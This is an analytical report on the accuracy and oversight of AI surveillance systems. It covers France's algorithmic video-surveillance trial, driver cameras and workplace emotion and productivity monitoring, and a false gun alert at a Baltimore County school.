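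### Why falls, weapons and bags were harder than trespassers

The software did best at detecting events that depend on where people are, how many there are and which way they are moving. To detect intrusions, for example, a technician draws a zone on the camera's picture and the software reports anyone who appears inside it, without needing to infer why they are there.

The software made errors even at this. A camera flattens a scene into two dimensions, so the head and chest of someone standing safely on a platform can appear to be over the track. At SNCF, the software at first raised alerts for passengers getting on and off trains. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing and canoeing site east of Paris, it raised them for animals, insects and branches moving in the wind.

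Other events on the list involve something that a single picture doesn't show. A person on the ground "after a fall", for example, can look much the same as someone who sat or lay down deliberately. In practice, the software often failed even to tell people from objects. The Paris police found during set-up that it confused people with any object of similar size, and they dropped the fallen-person category before using the system live. In Cannes, it reported the pavement as a fallen person. Wintics acknowledged that it had known about the weakness when it won the contract, but the ministry had wanted to test the category anyway.

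The software mistook attended objects for abandoned ones when it failed to detect their owners. It missed owners who were sitting down, who were partly hidden by their own luggage, or whose clothes were close in colour to the floor or wall. It also treated an abandoned bag as attended if a stranger stopped beside it, because it could not tell one person from another.

The trial's privacy rules partly caused that last error. In a European project called Prevent, RATP and SNCF had worked on matching a bag to its owner by clothing colour and general shape, without biometric data. The French law did not allow even that, and the two operators cancelled the live tests they had planned for 2024. The committee left Parliament to decide whether a future law should permit such matching. It would probably help operators find bags that really were abandoned, but it could also be used to follow a person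 from camera to camera.

Station furniture caused 94 of SNCF's 168 false object alerts, and reflections, puddles or patches of light caused another 35. The Comité d'évaluation considers it more serious that the software sometimes reported people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects. The cameras also have many more chances to make this mistake with someone who spends all day in a station than with a commuter.

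The committee found no case of anyone using the software in a discriminatory way. It based this finding mostly on the fact that users chose stations, events and cameras by the size of the crowds. But a fair choice of stations is not evidence that the software is equally accurate for everyone in them.

Only Cannes tested weapon detection, because Wintics had judged its own product too poor at it to offer. During the film festival in May 2024, people holding out their arms or scratching their noses set off false alarms. The software also missed some real weapons that police officers were wearing close to their bodies. Although a visible gun is a physical object, it covers few pixels when filmed from high on a wall, and the software seems to have relied heavily on the posture of the person holding it. Car headlights, flashing emergency lights, illuminated signs, and fountains reflecting a low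 sun set off false fire alerts in both products.

All of this software had passed a test at France's national metrology laboratory, which tried five competing products on footage that the interior ministry had made for the purpose. But on site, the users set up their cameras in fine weather and had to switch some of them off when heavy rain fell at the start of the Olympics. Extra furniture that SNCF had put in the Gare du Nord for the Games triggered new abandoned-object alerts. Cameras also moved when someone knocked or serviced them, so the zones drawn on their images covered the wrong places.

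### What retuning did at Cannes

During the film festival, Cannes ran the software on 17 cameras for 13 days, with one municipal police officer at a time watching the alerts around the clock. The system produced 37,194 alerts, or about one every 30 seconds. If each had taken 30 seconds to check, the officers would have spent their entire shifts checking them. RATP had about 100 alerts a day from 300 cameras, so each camera in Cannes produced about 500 times as many per day. The products and places differed, but settings probably explain much of the gap. RATP's system, for example, left at least 30 seconds between alerts from the same camera about the same zone.

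The city tried again later that year, at a music awards ceremony, a marathon and the Christmas market. It picked fixed cameras that were not too high up and had a resolution that suited the software. The supplier raised the thresholds, and a national police officer who knew the area joined the preparations. The officer watching the alerts got several screens and could do other work at the same time.

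Officers and managers told the Comité d'évaluation that having fewer false alarms had made a decisive difference. The software now detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol, which it had missed at the festival. It also flagged toy pistols. Only one of its alerts sent officers to the scene, and that was for a blunt katana someone had won at a fairground stall. The software still often mistook objects such as bag straps and pushchairs for weapons. At the marathon, its setting for the permitted direction of travel was reversed, and the supplier did not correct it until after the race.

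The gains came from where the cameras were, what the operators used them for and how much evidence the software needed before it raised an alert. They did not come from a better model, since the software could not learn on site. The higher thresholds probably caused some extra misses. The results for soldiers' rifles suggest that better camera positions more than made up for these in at least one category. In the others, the system may have raised fewer alerts partly because it missed more.

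The same doubt applies to some of the trial's best results. SNCF reported a precision of 100% for overcrowding during the Olympics, based on five alerts. Users often set a very high threshold for overcrowding, such as more than ten people at a density above five per square metre, and no crowd at the Cannes festival reached it. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd surges so high that the software raised no alerts during the Games. These settings spared operators needless interruptions, but they also make it impossible to judge how well the software recognises a surge.

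### The misses that nobody counted

Measuring misses requires knowing what happened on camera when the software raised no alert. The obvious method is to have people watch the same footage and compare what they see with the software's alerts, which takes many hours if the event is rare. The committee asked several times for checks on a sample of footage, but only some users did any, and only occasionally. They blamed a lack of time and staff. The committee accepted this explanation for events like crowd surges but was less persuaded for others.

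SNCF reviewed the incidents reported to its command post and found none that the software should have detected but missed. This is only mildly reassuring, because the review could reveal only misses that someone else had noticed and reported. It also found a gap in camera coverage during crowding problems at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, when none of the cameras set up to detect overcrowding had a view of a crowd dense enough to qualify.

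The Paris police made no such checks until the committee prompted one. On a visit to Vaires-sur-Marne, its members saw that the software had detected two police patrols entering the forbidden zone, and asked whether any other patrols had been there that day. There had been none, so the software had detected both, but two detections out of two is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 16%.

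The Comité d'évaluation would have liked staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag on a platform or walking into a forbidden zone, and to record whether an alert followed. These tests would have taken little effort for intrusions and bags. Detectors can perform better on staged events than on real ones, as the trials of fall detectors showed, but the tests would at least have exposed the worst failures. Without a detection rate, nobody can work out whether the thresholds users chose were sensible.

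### Where an alert was worth having

The Olympics were a poor place to demonstrate the software because there were so many police officers, soldiers, guards and volunteers around that somebody was usually looking at the problem already. On one visit, the committee found a camera trained on a side entrance where police officers were checking everyone who came in. A missed alert would have changed nothing, so C_miss in the expected-cost rule was close to zero.

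An alert is also worthless if nobody can respond in time. SNCF left the software off in stations where the nearest guard was several minutes away, because a person crossing the tracks would be gone before the guard arrived. It also left the software off in stations that already had plenty of staff, including those near the Stade de France. It used the software in the remaining stations, which had too few staff to watch every area but enough to reach one quickly.

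At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Paris police pointed the cameras at a large uninhabited area across the river from the competition, where they had no permanent patrols. Officers on bicycles could get there fast, and a drone could take a closer look before they set off. The police made their only intervention there. SNCF made seven in the whole trial, mostly for people in forbidden zones. RATP made a few and says its teams' response time after an alert fell by half.

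Counting only interventions may understate the benefit of alerts, because an operator who sees that a bag is harmless has also done something useful. This is particularly true for SNCF, which has to set up a security cordon for about 14,000 abandoned objects a year. RATP reasonably hopes that faster checks will spare it some cordons and sniffer-dog searches, but the software that SNCF and RATP tested was worst at detecting abandoned objects.

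### Two readings of the same results

All four users wanted to continue. Five of the six SNCF operators who answered an internal survey were in favour, and one operator told the committee that the false alarms didn't bother him because he could always see what had caused them. RATP's staff were similarly enthusiastic. In Paris and Cannes, the many irrelevant alerts discouraged some officers at first, but those officers came to like the system more as the settings improved. During the Olympics, one Paris officer thought the system might be the future but was not ready yet.

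These opinions deserve some weight, since operators know best whether a tool makes their shift easier, but they are weaker evidence that the public is safer. The users had put effort into the project, and many wanted it to do more, including detecting fights and street vendors and tracking individuals. Their frustration with the legal procedure was sometimes understandable. When a stone marten damaged fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes on three nights in a row, the Paris police, who did not yet know the cause, considered using the software to find out when the intruder came. The paperwork would have taken too long and the law may not have allowed this use, so an officer identified the animal by watching the recordings.

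*Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), written for the Senate's law committee, was more cautious. It concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. Only two products had been tested, most events had lasted two or three days, and the exceptional police presence had hidden any value the alerts had. The trial had cost about €0.9 million. The report recommended extending it, with better training, clearer public information and a stronger evaluation.

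A sceptic could object that if poor results count as a reason to test for longer, no result can end a trial. The evidence on falls and fires was already strong enough to stop using that software, because neither product came close to working. The Senate's position is easier to defend for intrusions, where the software often worked and the open question was whether anyone needed it.

The Comité d'évaluation expected newer products based on vision-language models to perform very well and to be harder to regulate. The trial's error rates are therefore a poor guide to how accurate a system bought in late 2026 would be. The finding that most correct alerts were useless will probably still hold, because a better model would detect the same maintenance workers.

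### The trial's legal status in late 2026

The original law let the trial run until 31 March 2025. Parliament first tried to extend it through a law on transport security. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Contribution exterieure LQDN 2025 885 DC* (2025), the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, objected only on procedural grounds, because the extension had no connection with the original bill. Parliament then renewed the trial until 2027, citing the 2030 Winter Olympics.

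A further law, RIPOST, extended it to 2030. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld nearly all of that law in the summer of 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). Laurent Nuñez, the minister behind the law, had run the Paris police during the Games. In September 2024, before the evaluation was complete, he told a parliamentary committee that he strongly favoured renewal.

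The trial is still officially an experiment, but a much broader one. The Sénat's record of the debate describes the measure as an extension and widening of its scope. Besides events, the software can now cover the surroundings of buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. An authorisation can last three months, and the authorities can renew it while the threat continues. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that campaigns against the technology, argues that this allows near-permanent use. In September 2026, the ministry had not yet named the buildings, and it was unclear whether the evaluation committee would continue.

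Longer authorisations address one weakness of the first trial, since users needed weeks to get the settings right. But data on misses will still be lacking unless someone is assigned to collect it.

Shops remain outside the scheme. Midy tried to add his proposal on shoplifting software to the RIPOST law, but the joint committee of the two chambers rejected it. France's data protection authority had already found that Veesion's product did not comply with the law. In June 2024, a judge at the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, refused the company's urgent request to suspend that finding. According to La Quadrature du Net, shops are still installing such software on a large scale.

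### London and the American airports

Transport for London ran a similar trial at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London, from October 2022 to September 2023. The Comité d'évaluation reproduces a French interior ministry note that briefly describes it. The original aim was to catch fare dodgers, but the software also looked for crowd surges and for criminal and antisocial behaviour. Assaults proved hard to detect, and several times a passenger set off an alert by raising an arm, much as people did in Cannes. Police officers also showed weapons to the cameras outside opening hours to train the software to recognise weapons. The note concludes that the trial served mainly to improve the algorithms, so passengers were helping to develop a product that the station was also using to watch them.

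"Antisocial behaviour" is a much vaguer target than the French list, and an American programme with a still vaguer target had little evidence behind it. From 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) posted officers at airports to look, without software, for signs of stress, fear or deception, and to send passengers who showed enough of them for extra screening. The programme had cost about $900 million by 2013, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed it. The GAO found that, in decades of research, people had detected deception from behaviour no better than chance or only slightly better, and it recommended that the TSA limit further spending. In 2017 it examined the TSA's revised list of 36 signs and found no valid evidence for 28 of them.

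Under the French safeguard, a person checks every alert. An operator looking at a live picture can usually tell whether somebody is standing on a railway track, but the GAO's findings on the airport programme give little reason to expect that the same operator could tell whether a nervous passenger means harm.

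## What studies of monitored workers found

Station operators see a passenger for a few minutes and usually have no idea who they are. A delivery driver may spend a whole shift on one camera, and whoever receives the alerts knows her name and may be able to cut her hours. Employers have a good reason to watch drivers. Roadway incidents killed 1,157 American workers in 2014, a quarter of all deaths from workplace injuries, according to *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016). The safety argument is harder to make for software that reads workers' moods or counts their idle minutes.

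### From a hard brake to a score

In the driver-camera systems that researchers have tested most carefully, people did most of the interpreting. An accelerometer registered a sudden force, a camera saved the seconds before and after it, and vendor staff watched the clip and coded what the driver was doing. Newer cameras use action-recognition software to detect a phone or closing eyes. The software often runs on a computer inside the vehicle, so the camera can warn the driver immediately.

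Tailgating is mostly arithmetic. The usual measure is headway, the time the vehicle would take to reach the point where the one in front is now:

$$\text{headway}=\frac{\text{distance to the vehicle ahead}}{\text{speed}}$$

At 60 mph a truck covers about 27 metres a second, so a gap of 27 metres is a headway of one second. The vendor in Bell and colleagues' study coded headways of up to four seconds as unsafe and divided them into four grades. Headway is calculated only from the gap and the truck's speed, regardless of how the gap arose. If a car cuts in 20 metres ahead, the headway drops to about 0.75 seconds even though the truck driver did nothing to close the gap.

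Vendors then turn behaviours into points. In the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010), the vendor, DriveCam, scored an unfastened seat belt as 3 and a near-crash by an unbelted driver on a cell phone as 11. Safety managers typically received clips with 5 points or more to discuss with the driver. Employers can also count such points toward a bonus or a disciplinary record.

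Fewer clips don't always mean safer driving. Drivers learn to brake gently enough to avoid triggering the camera, but may go on texting. The vendor in Bell and colleagues' study therefore adjusted the triggers from time to time to keep clips coming in. This is sensible if managers use the clips for coaching, but a driver whose bonus depended on few clips would have to keep improving to stop the number from rising.

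### Trials of monitoring with coaching

Hickman and Hanowski, who wrote the federal report and published the results again in 2011, put recorders in 50 trucks at each of two companies. For four weeks, the recorders gave drivers and managers no feedback. For the next 13 weeks, a light flashed when the recorder saved a clip, and managers could watch the clips and coach drivers. Risky events per 10,000 miles fell from 1.9 to 1.2 at the long-haul company and from 4.0 to 1.9 at the short-haul one. Severe events also fell, but there were too few to rule out chance.

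The trial had no control group, so a change in routes or weather could explain some of the improvement. At the short-haul company, drivers also sabotaged the system by blocking the face camera. The system recorded 276 of these events during the coaching phase, against 2 in the first four weeks. Analysts counted only 117 risky events in the same phase. If about 130 of the blocked clips hid an uncounted risky act, there was no improvement. The long-haul company, whose managers had a better relationship with their drivers, had ten blocked clips in the whole trial.

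Bell and colleagues, most of whom worked for the US government's occupational safety institute, ran a stronger trial with 315 vehicles at 20 sites. Some sites had only warning lights in one period and lights plus coaching with video in another, while control sites had neither. The vendor routinely adjusted the triggers, which could have biased the results, so the researchers used a separate trigger fixed at a sensitive level and analysed one random clip per vehicle per day.

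After allowing for each group's starting point, coaching plus lights cut the odds of serious risky driving in a clip to 0.52 times the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.82). A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so if 10% of clips would otherwise have shown serious risky driving, about 5.5% would have shown it with coaching and lights. Lights alone gave an odds ratio of 0.86 (interval 0.51 to 1.43), so they may have had no effect. The coached sites were still doing better than the control sites after all the feedback stopped.

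Of the clips with a clear view, 55% showed no risky driving. This shows how often a company could wrongly blame drivers if it treated every jolt as an offence without watching the video. It isn't a commercial product's false-alarm rate, because the researchers had made the trigger more sensitive than a customer's would be.

In a newer study by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, drivers received coaching for nine months. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, high-severity events were down 73% at one fleet and 69% at another in the two months after the researchers removed the system. About 95% of recorded events were low-severity, so a manager who tried to discuss every event would spend most of the time on minor ones.

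These trials measured risky events. There is less evidence on crashes, partly because DriveCam and the vendor in Bell and colleagues' trial both declined to score collisions for fear of liability. Transport Topics' *Fleets Deploy AI to Enable In-Cab Driver Coaching* reports that one American haulier had 15% fewer accidents in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after installing Samsara's cameras. But weather could easily cause a difference that large between two quarters at a single company. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ATRI Wants Motor Carriers for Driver-Facing Camera Study* reports that in mid-2026 the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research body, was still asking fleets for before-and-after safety data.

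Interviews support the emphasis on coaching. Hazarika, Scott and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 managers and some drivers for *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?*. They concluded that video helps when managers use it to work out what happened, and that drivers grow numb to constant alerts, much as people did in the alarm experiments. Managers may overrate their own coaching, but Bell and colleagues' trial also supports coaching.

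### False flags in Amazon vans

The best-known disputes concern the Netradyne cameras in Amazon's delivery vans, which face both the road and the driver. According to a Motherboard article reposted by the AI Incident Database, the camera uploads footage after an event, which Amazon and the delivery company can see, and the event affects the driver's safety score for the week. In some cases the driver also hears a spoken reprimand.

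People who worked with the cameras described several kinds of false flag. The cameras mistook yield signs for stop signs and a few times reported a stop sign on a dirt road that had none. In other cases they detected the action correctly but not the reason for it, as when drivers pulled past a stop sign to see around a bush. A Los Angeles driver quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon's AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul* said that the voice shouted whenever another car cut in, which is the headway problem described above. Another driver told Fortune (2023) that a colleague had received a phone violation for scratching his beard, though her account is second-hand and she said the flag was disputed.

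Amazon called some of the coverage misleading. It told the Washington Examiner that base pay never changes, that the delivery companies decide whether to reward safe driving, and that those companies can appeal against an event. But a driver who loses a bonus over a false flag still earns less. Amazon also told the paper that accidents had fallen by 48% and distracted driving by 75%, and in 2023 it told Fortune that collisions had fallen by 35%. It did not explain how it had calculated any of these figures. The figure for distracted driving presumably comes from the cameras. If so, it would also improve if drivers stopped making harmless movements that the cameras mistake for distraction, such as scratching their beards.

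Even an accurate camera can produce many false reports on a delivery route. Suppose a driver passes 100 stop signs a day and the camera wrongly reports a violation at 1% of them. She will get about five false reports in a five-day week, and they all count towards the same weekly score.

### Reading emotions from faces and voices

If a camera system mistakes a beard for a phone, anyone who watches the clip can correct it. Emotion recognition is harder to check because nobody can see the emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review of research on faces by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But angry people often don't scowl, people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating, and expressions vary between cultures and situations.

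Suppose, with invented figures, that a shop assistant is angry for 5% of her shift, and scowls for 30% of that time and 5% of the rest. Even software that detected scowls perfectly would be right only 24% of the time (0.015/0.0625) if it labelled every scowl as anger. Newer software that also uses voice, posture and context may well do better than software that uses the face alone. To show that it does, a vendor would need to know what workers were actually feeling, and labels supplied by other viewers are only guesses about that.

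Researchers have mostly asked workers what they expect or fear. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers for *Emotion AI at Work* (2023). The workers saw emotion AI as a deep invasion of privacy, and the researchers concluded that people might fake the emotions their employer wanted, partly to keep their real ones private. If they did, the software would give better readings to workers who were better at faking. In the same year, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues analysed written answers from 395 American adults, who saw some possible benefits, such as support for their wellbeing, but many more risks. Both studies are evidence about trust and behaviour, but neither tested a product or measured how often the software is wrong.

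Later evidence comes mainly from *Digital Surveillance*, a 2025 report for which GAO, the congressional auditor, reviewed 122 studies and interviewed 11 organisations. One researcher told GAO that call-centre software can mark workers down for not sounding cheerful on calls where cheerfulness would be inappropriate. Others said such tools may penalise people with accents or attribute negative emotions to the faces of some racial groups more than others. These are experts' warnings, and measuring the differences would require an audit with matched recordings.

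### What the European ban covers

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025. It was not in the Commission's original 2021 proposal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that a system must meet several conditions at once before the ban applies, which makes the ban fairly narrow.

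One condition of the ban is that the system uses biometric data. The law firm Freshfields reports that under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which give its interpretation of the law, biometric data includes facial expressions, posture, movement and typing rhythm. The content of a message doesn't count. The ban therefore stops an employer from inferring frustration from how someone types, but not from what they write. It also covers a call centre's workers but not its customers, whose emotions the centre may track through voice analysis, according to another law firm, CMS.

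The Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions, so software that detects a tired pilot is outside the ban. A camera that warns a drowsy truck driver should be too, for the same reason. The medical and safety exception is for systems that do infer emotions, and the Commission reads it narrowly. Lewis Silkin (2025) explains that an employer can't use the exception to look for burnout or depression, even if the aim is to help.

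The guidelines also apply the ban to inferring intentions, though the article mentions only emotions. This could affect many systems that infer purpose from movement. A camera system that reports that a shop worker put something in her pocket is describing an action. If the software concludes from her posture that she means to steal, it seems to be inferring an intention from biometric data in a workplace, and preventing theft is hard to present as a medical or safety reason. However, the guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and the courts ultimately decide what the article means.

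### When idle time counts as slacking

Productivity software often records much less than a camera does. It may log keystrokes, mouse movements or parcel scans, and treat a gap as idle time. A manager who reads idle time as slacking is inferring a motive from a lack of recorded activity.

Suppose an analyst spends five hours of an eight-hour day at her keyboard, two reading on paper and one helping a new colleague. The software would record her as active for 63% of the day. Someone who jiggled a mouse for eight hours would score 100%, and GAO reports that some workers do this to meet their targets. The score rewards people for looking busy on the one measure their employer chose.

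All 11 organisations that GAO interviewed said that employers could misinterpret productivity data. In one example, a hotel housekeeper can't finish a room because there are no clean towels. A supervisor on site would know why, but software would record only that the room was late. Productivity targets can also be unfair if the employer based them on a group with few older or disabled workers. An earlier GAO report on public comments raised the same problem for disabled people who need more time for a task.

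GAO found 13 studies in which monitoring could reduce the risk of injury and four in which it increased the risk. These counts are a poor basis for concluding that benefits outnumber harms by three to one, because the 13 include papers on the design of a radio-tag antenna and on sensors for muscle fatigue, rather than comparisons of injuries before and after a company installed monitoring. One of the four studies that found increased risk is about injuries among delivery workers in New York. How an employer uses the tool probably matters more than the number of studies on each side. Monitoring for hazards can protect workers, but they may rush if their speed is monitored. A delivery company could even use cameras to penalise speeding while setting schedules that drivers can't meet without speeding.

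Eight studies in the review linked constant surveillance to worse mental health, and six linked worse mental health to employers' lack of openness about what they collect. GAO acknowledges that much of this research relies on self-reports and that few studies used clinical measures or followed people over time. Stressful workplaces may also install more monitoring, so the software may not cause all of the stress.

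### Whether workers could see the evidence and appeal

Workers' protection against a wrong reading depended on what the system did with it and on who could challenge it.

| System | Response to a reading | Evidence shown to the worker | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorders in the truck trials | Warning light, then an alert to a manager | Video during coaching, though rarely at the short-haul company | No formal process reported |
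| Cameras in Amazon vans | Alert with a clip, and a change to the weekly score | Footage went to Amazon and the delivery company | Through the delivery company |
| Emotion and tone software | Varied, from an alert to a lower evaluation | Workers often did not know what employers collected | No general process reported |
| Productivity scores | Varied, from an alert to a decision without human review | Same as for emotion software | Some workers had no supervisor to ask |

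None of these systems deferred by asking the worker for an explanation before recording the event. Some newer truck cameras come closer, as long as their nudges to drivers don't also lower the drivers' scores. The president of the haulier with 15% fewer accidents told Transport Topics that drivers get "so many nudges" before the company hears about a problem.

Motive, another camera company, introduced a confidence score in April 2026. Events with low scores go to its own reviewers, and those with high scores go straight to the fleet's managers. This saves reviewers' time, but if a camera mistook every yield sign for a stop sign and gave those readings high scores, all the mistakes would reach managers unreviewed. Motive could catch such errors by also reviewing a random sample of the high-scoring events.

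The delivery company has to file any appeal to Amazon, which takes time, and it may not bother unless the event hurts its own scorecard. The driver knows why she stopped past the sign, but she has to persuade her employer to argue with Amazon, its most important customer. *What Trump Delivered for Amazon* (Eidelson, 2026) describes a federal labour case about how far Amazon itself controls these drivers.

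American workers have also lost some official guidance on appeals. In October 2024, the Department of Labor advised employers to keep humans in charge of monitoring tools and to let workers correct data used in important decisions, but it had removed the advice from its website by January 2025. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had told companies buying surveillance-based scores from outside firms that workers may have a right to dispute the scores under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, according to GAO. The Act remains in force, but workers now have less help working out whether it applies.

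### Why error rates stay unknown

Surveys can show whether workers accept a system. In a 2023 ATRI survey, truck drivers rated driver-facing cameras 2.2 out of 10 on average, according to Transport Topics' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers*. Truck News' *Truckers not fans of driver-facing cameras due to privacy concerns* reports that approval was 87% higher where companies used the footage for coaching and training, which is still about 4 out of 10 at most. Drivers can dislike an accurate camera because it invades their privacy, so a low rating doesn't show how often the camera is wrong.

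Interviews are better for learning how a system fails and how people adapt to it, such as by covering a lens or faking a smile, than for measuring how often it fails. The report of a camera mistaking a hand on a beard for phone use is reason enough to include people touching their faces in tests, but it isn't evidence of whether this happens in one in ten phone alerts or one in ten thousand. To find out, independent reviewers would need to check a random sample of alerts. To count what the camera missed, they would also need footage in which it reported nothing.

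Employers and vendors hold that footage and have reasons to keep it private. One good reason is that the videos show identifiable people at work, but footage can also be used against a company in court. An executive at Isaac Instruments, a camera supplier, told Transport Topics that evidence of repeated risky behaviour is a liability if a fleet has not dealt with it. ATRI has promised participating fleets that it will publish their data only in aggregate. Federal agencies can't supply the missing evidence because they don't track which complaints involve digital surveillance.

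Publishing the results of appeals would be an easy first step toward estimating how many flags are wrong. If 1,000 flags led to 100 appeals and 60 of those succeeded, at least about 6% of the flags were probably wrong. The true share could be much higher, since many workers won't know they were flagged or won't think an appeal is worth the effort.

### Safety against error and stress

The trials give good support for one use of driver cameras, in which a manager and a driver watch a clip together and discuss it. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of their time, and the driver can explain that he was scratching his beard. Because crashes kill people, the expected-cost rule would justify such a conversation even when the system's reading is far from certain.

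The same evidence doesn't justify docking pay, because none of these trials tested whether penalties make drivers safer than coaching does. If a company already coaches its drivers, C_miss in the expected-cost rule is only the extra safety a penalty would add, which may be small, or even negative if drivers respond by covering the lens. Wrongly taking a driver's bonus still harms the driver, so the threshold for a penalty should be very high, and a person should watch the clip first.

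Employers can reduce some of the stress without giving up any safety. Drivers in Hickman and Hanowski's trial complained that the recorder could still save video and sound while they were off duty in the sleeping compartment. ATRI now recommends that driver-facing cameras switch off whenever the truck is parked.

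## Investigations of false gun alerts in schools

A false gun alert can bring armed police to a school. On 20 October 2025, after one such alert, officers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed their guns at and handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the office's findings that November.

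The school district uses Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert that searches security video for objects resembling firearms. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that detections above a set threshold go first to Omnilert's monitoring staff, who can forward them to the district. Safety staff at the district's central office then validate or cancel each alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff receive the alerts too, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

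### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends out an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reports the alert to the school's resource officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first police officer arrives |

The student, Taki Allen, was waiting with friends for a ride home after football practice. By 7:06, three people had looked at the alert and correctly decided he was no threat.

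According to the inspector general's account, the principal at first missed the cancellation of the alert. The alert had arrived as a text message with a link, and the principal opened the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The cancellation came as another text, which someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook. The principal noticed it only after trying to reach safety staff and then hearing from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

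Because it was after school hours, the resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, passed the report to the precinct. The officers who drove to Kenwood were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon", although three people had already rejected the software reading behind that report.

Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials in November 2026. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises their complaint. According to the complaint, at least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers handcuffed and searched all four. After they found nothing, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running, because "that would have been a real problem". No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

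### What set off the alert

According to the inspector general, the software flagged a threat because of the position and angle of Allen's hand, not simply because it mistook a blue crisp packet for a gun. His hand was near his hip or pocket and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* reports that Omnilert's spokesperson instead blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and "the way it was being held". Allen gave a different description, telling a local television station that he had held the bag with "two hands and one finger out", according to CNN.

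The first two explanations overlap, and Matthews reports that the inspector general also mentioned the object's reflective properties. Looking at a picture afterwards is a poor way to find out which feature triggered the alert. Omnilert could test this by filming the same hand position with a matt bag, a shiny bag and no bag. The result would affect the remedy, because a school can improve its lighting but can't control where students put their hands.

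The lawsuit alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that a firearm was present. One mistake at 90% is no evidence of poor calibration, since one such reading in ten should be wrong. But very few of the alerts sent to the district turned out to need the police, so if most of them had scores that high, that would be evidence of poor calibration.

### Thousands of alerts

The inspector general found that the software was searching images from 9,500 cameras, though the district's own figure was "over 7,000". The software had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96% of what the software flagged. If both percentages cover the same period, about 400 of every 10,000 objects the software flagged reached the district, and fewer than four required a call to the police.

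The students' lawyers describe this as a false-positive rate above 99%. Matthews points out that some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the software was not necessarily wrong about all of them. The French station trials had a similar gap between correct alerts and useful ones. But the share of alerts that require armed officers matters more when deciding whether to send them, and that share is below 1% before anyone at the district has looked at the picture.

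If missing a real gunman is 100 times as bad as a wrongful armed stop, the expected-cost rule puts the threshold for sending armed police at about 1%, and an unreviewed alert would fall just below it. A ratio of 1,000 would lower the threshold to 0.1% and might justify sending police before the review. Sending them after three people had cancelled the alert would be much harder to justify. The ratio can't be raised indefinitely, because an officer who misreads a frightened teenager's movement may shoot him.

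The number of alerts also helps explain why the principal and the central office reacted so differently. If "thousands" means 5,000, the central office handled about seven a day over two years, while the district's 165 schools averaged a little more than one a month each. The reviewers would have learned that alerts are nearly always harmless, which a principal would have had far less chance to learn.

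### A correct decision that bound nobody

People made every decision after the software's alert. A human check worked as intended, cancelling the alert within two minutes, but the cancellation failed because the next person could start a police response without knowing about it.

Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department. One mistake was that the system didn't wait for the district to review the alert before sending it to people who only needed to be aware of it, as well as to those who had to judge the image. Delaying the alert until 7:06 for people who only needed to be aware of it would have spared the principal an unreviewed alert, but with a real gunman, those two minutes might have mattered to someone who could lock the doors. It would be safer for the link to open a page showing the alert's current status, so that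 anyone enlarging the image would see whether the alert had been cancelled.

Nobody deferred at 7:17, though there was a good case for doing so. The principal was looking at the same evidence the reviewers had rejected, and it was by then 13 minutes old. Someone could have checked a live camera for the boys or confirmed the alert's status with the central office. District procedure required administrators to work with the central office, but the principal's difficulty reaching safety staff shows that administrators also needed instructions for when nobody answers.

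The police then treated the report as reliable. The complaint says the responding officers had not seen the cancellation, even though one of the people who issued it worked with their department. An officer who knew that the call came from a camera alert, and that such alerts rarely need police, would have had reason to observe the boys before drawing a gun.

The district's superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology. Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed. These statements fairly describe events up to 7:06, but they leave out the delivery of the cancellation, which is also part of a system for alerting people.

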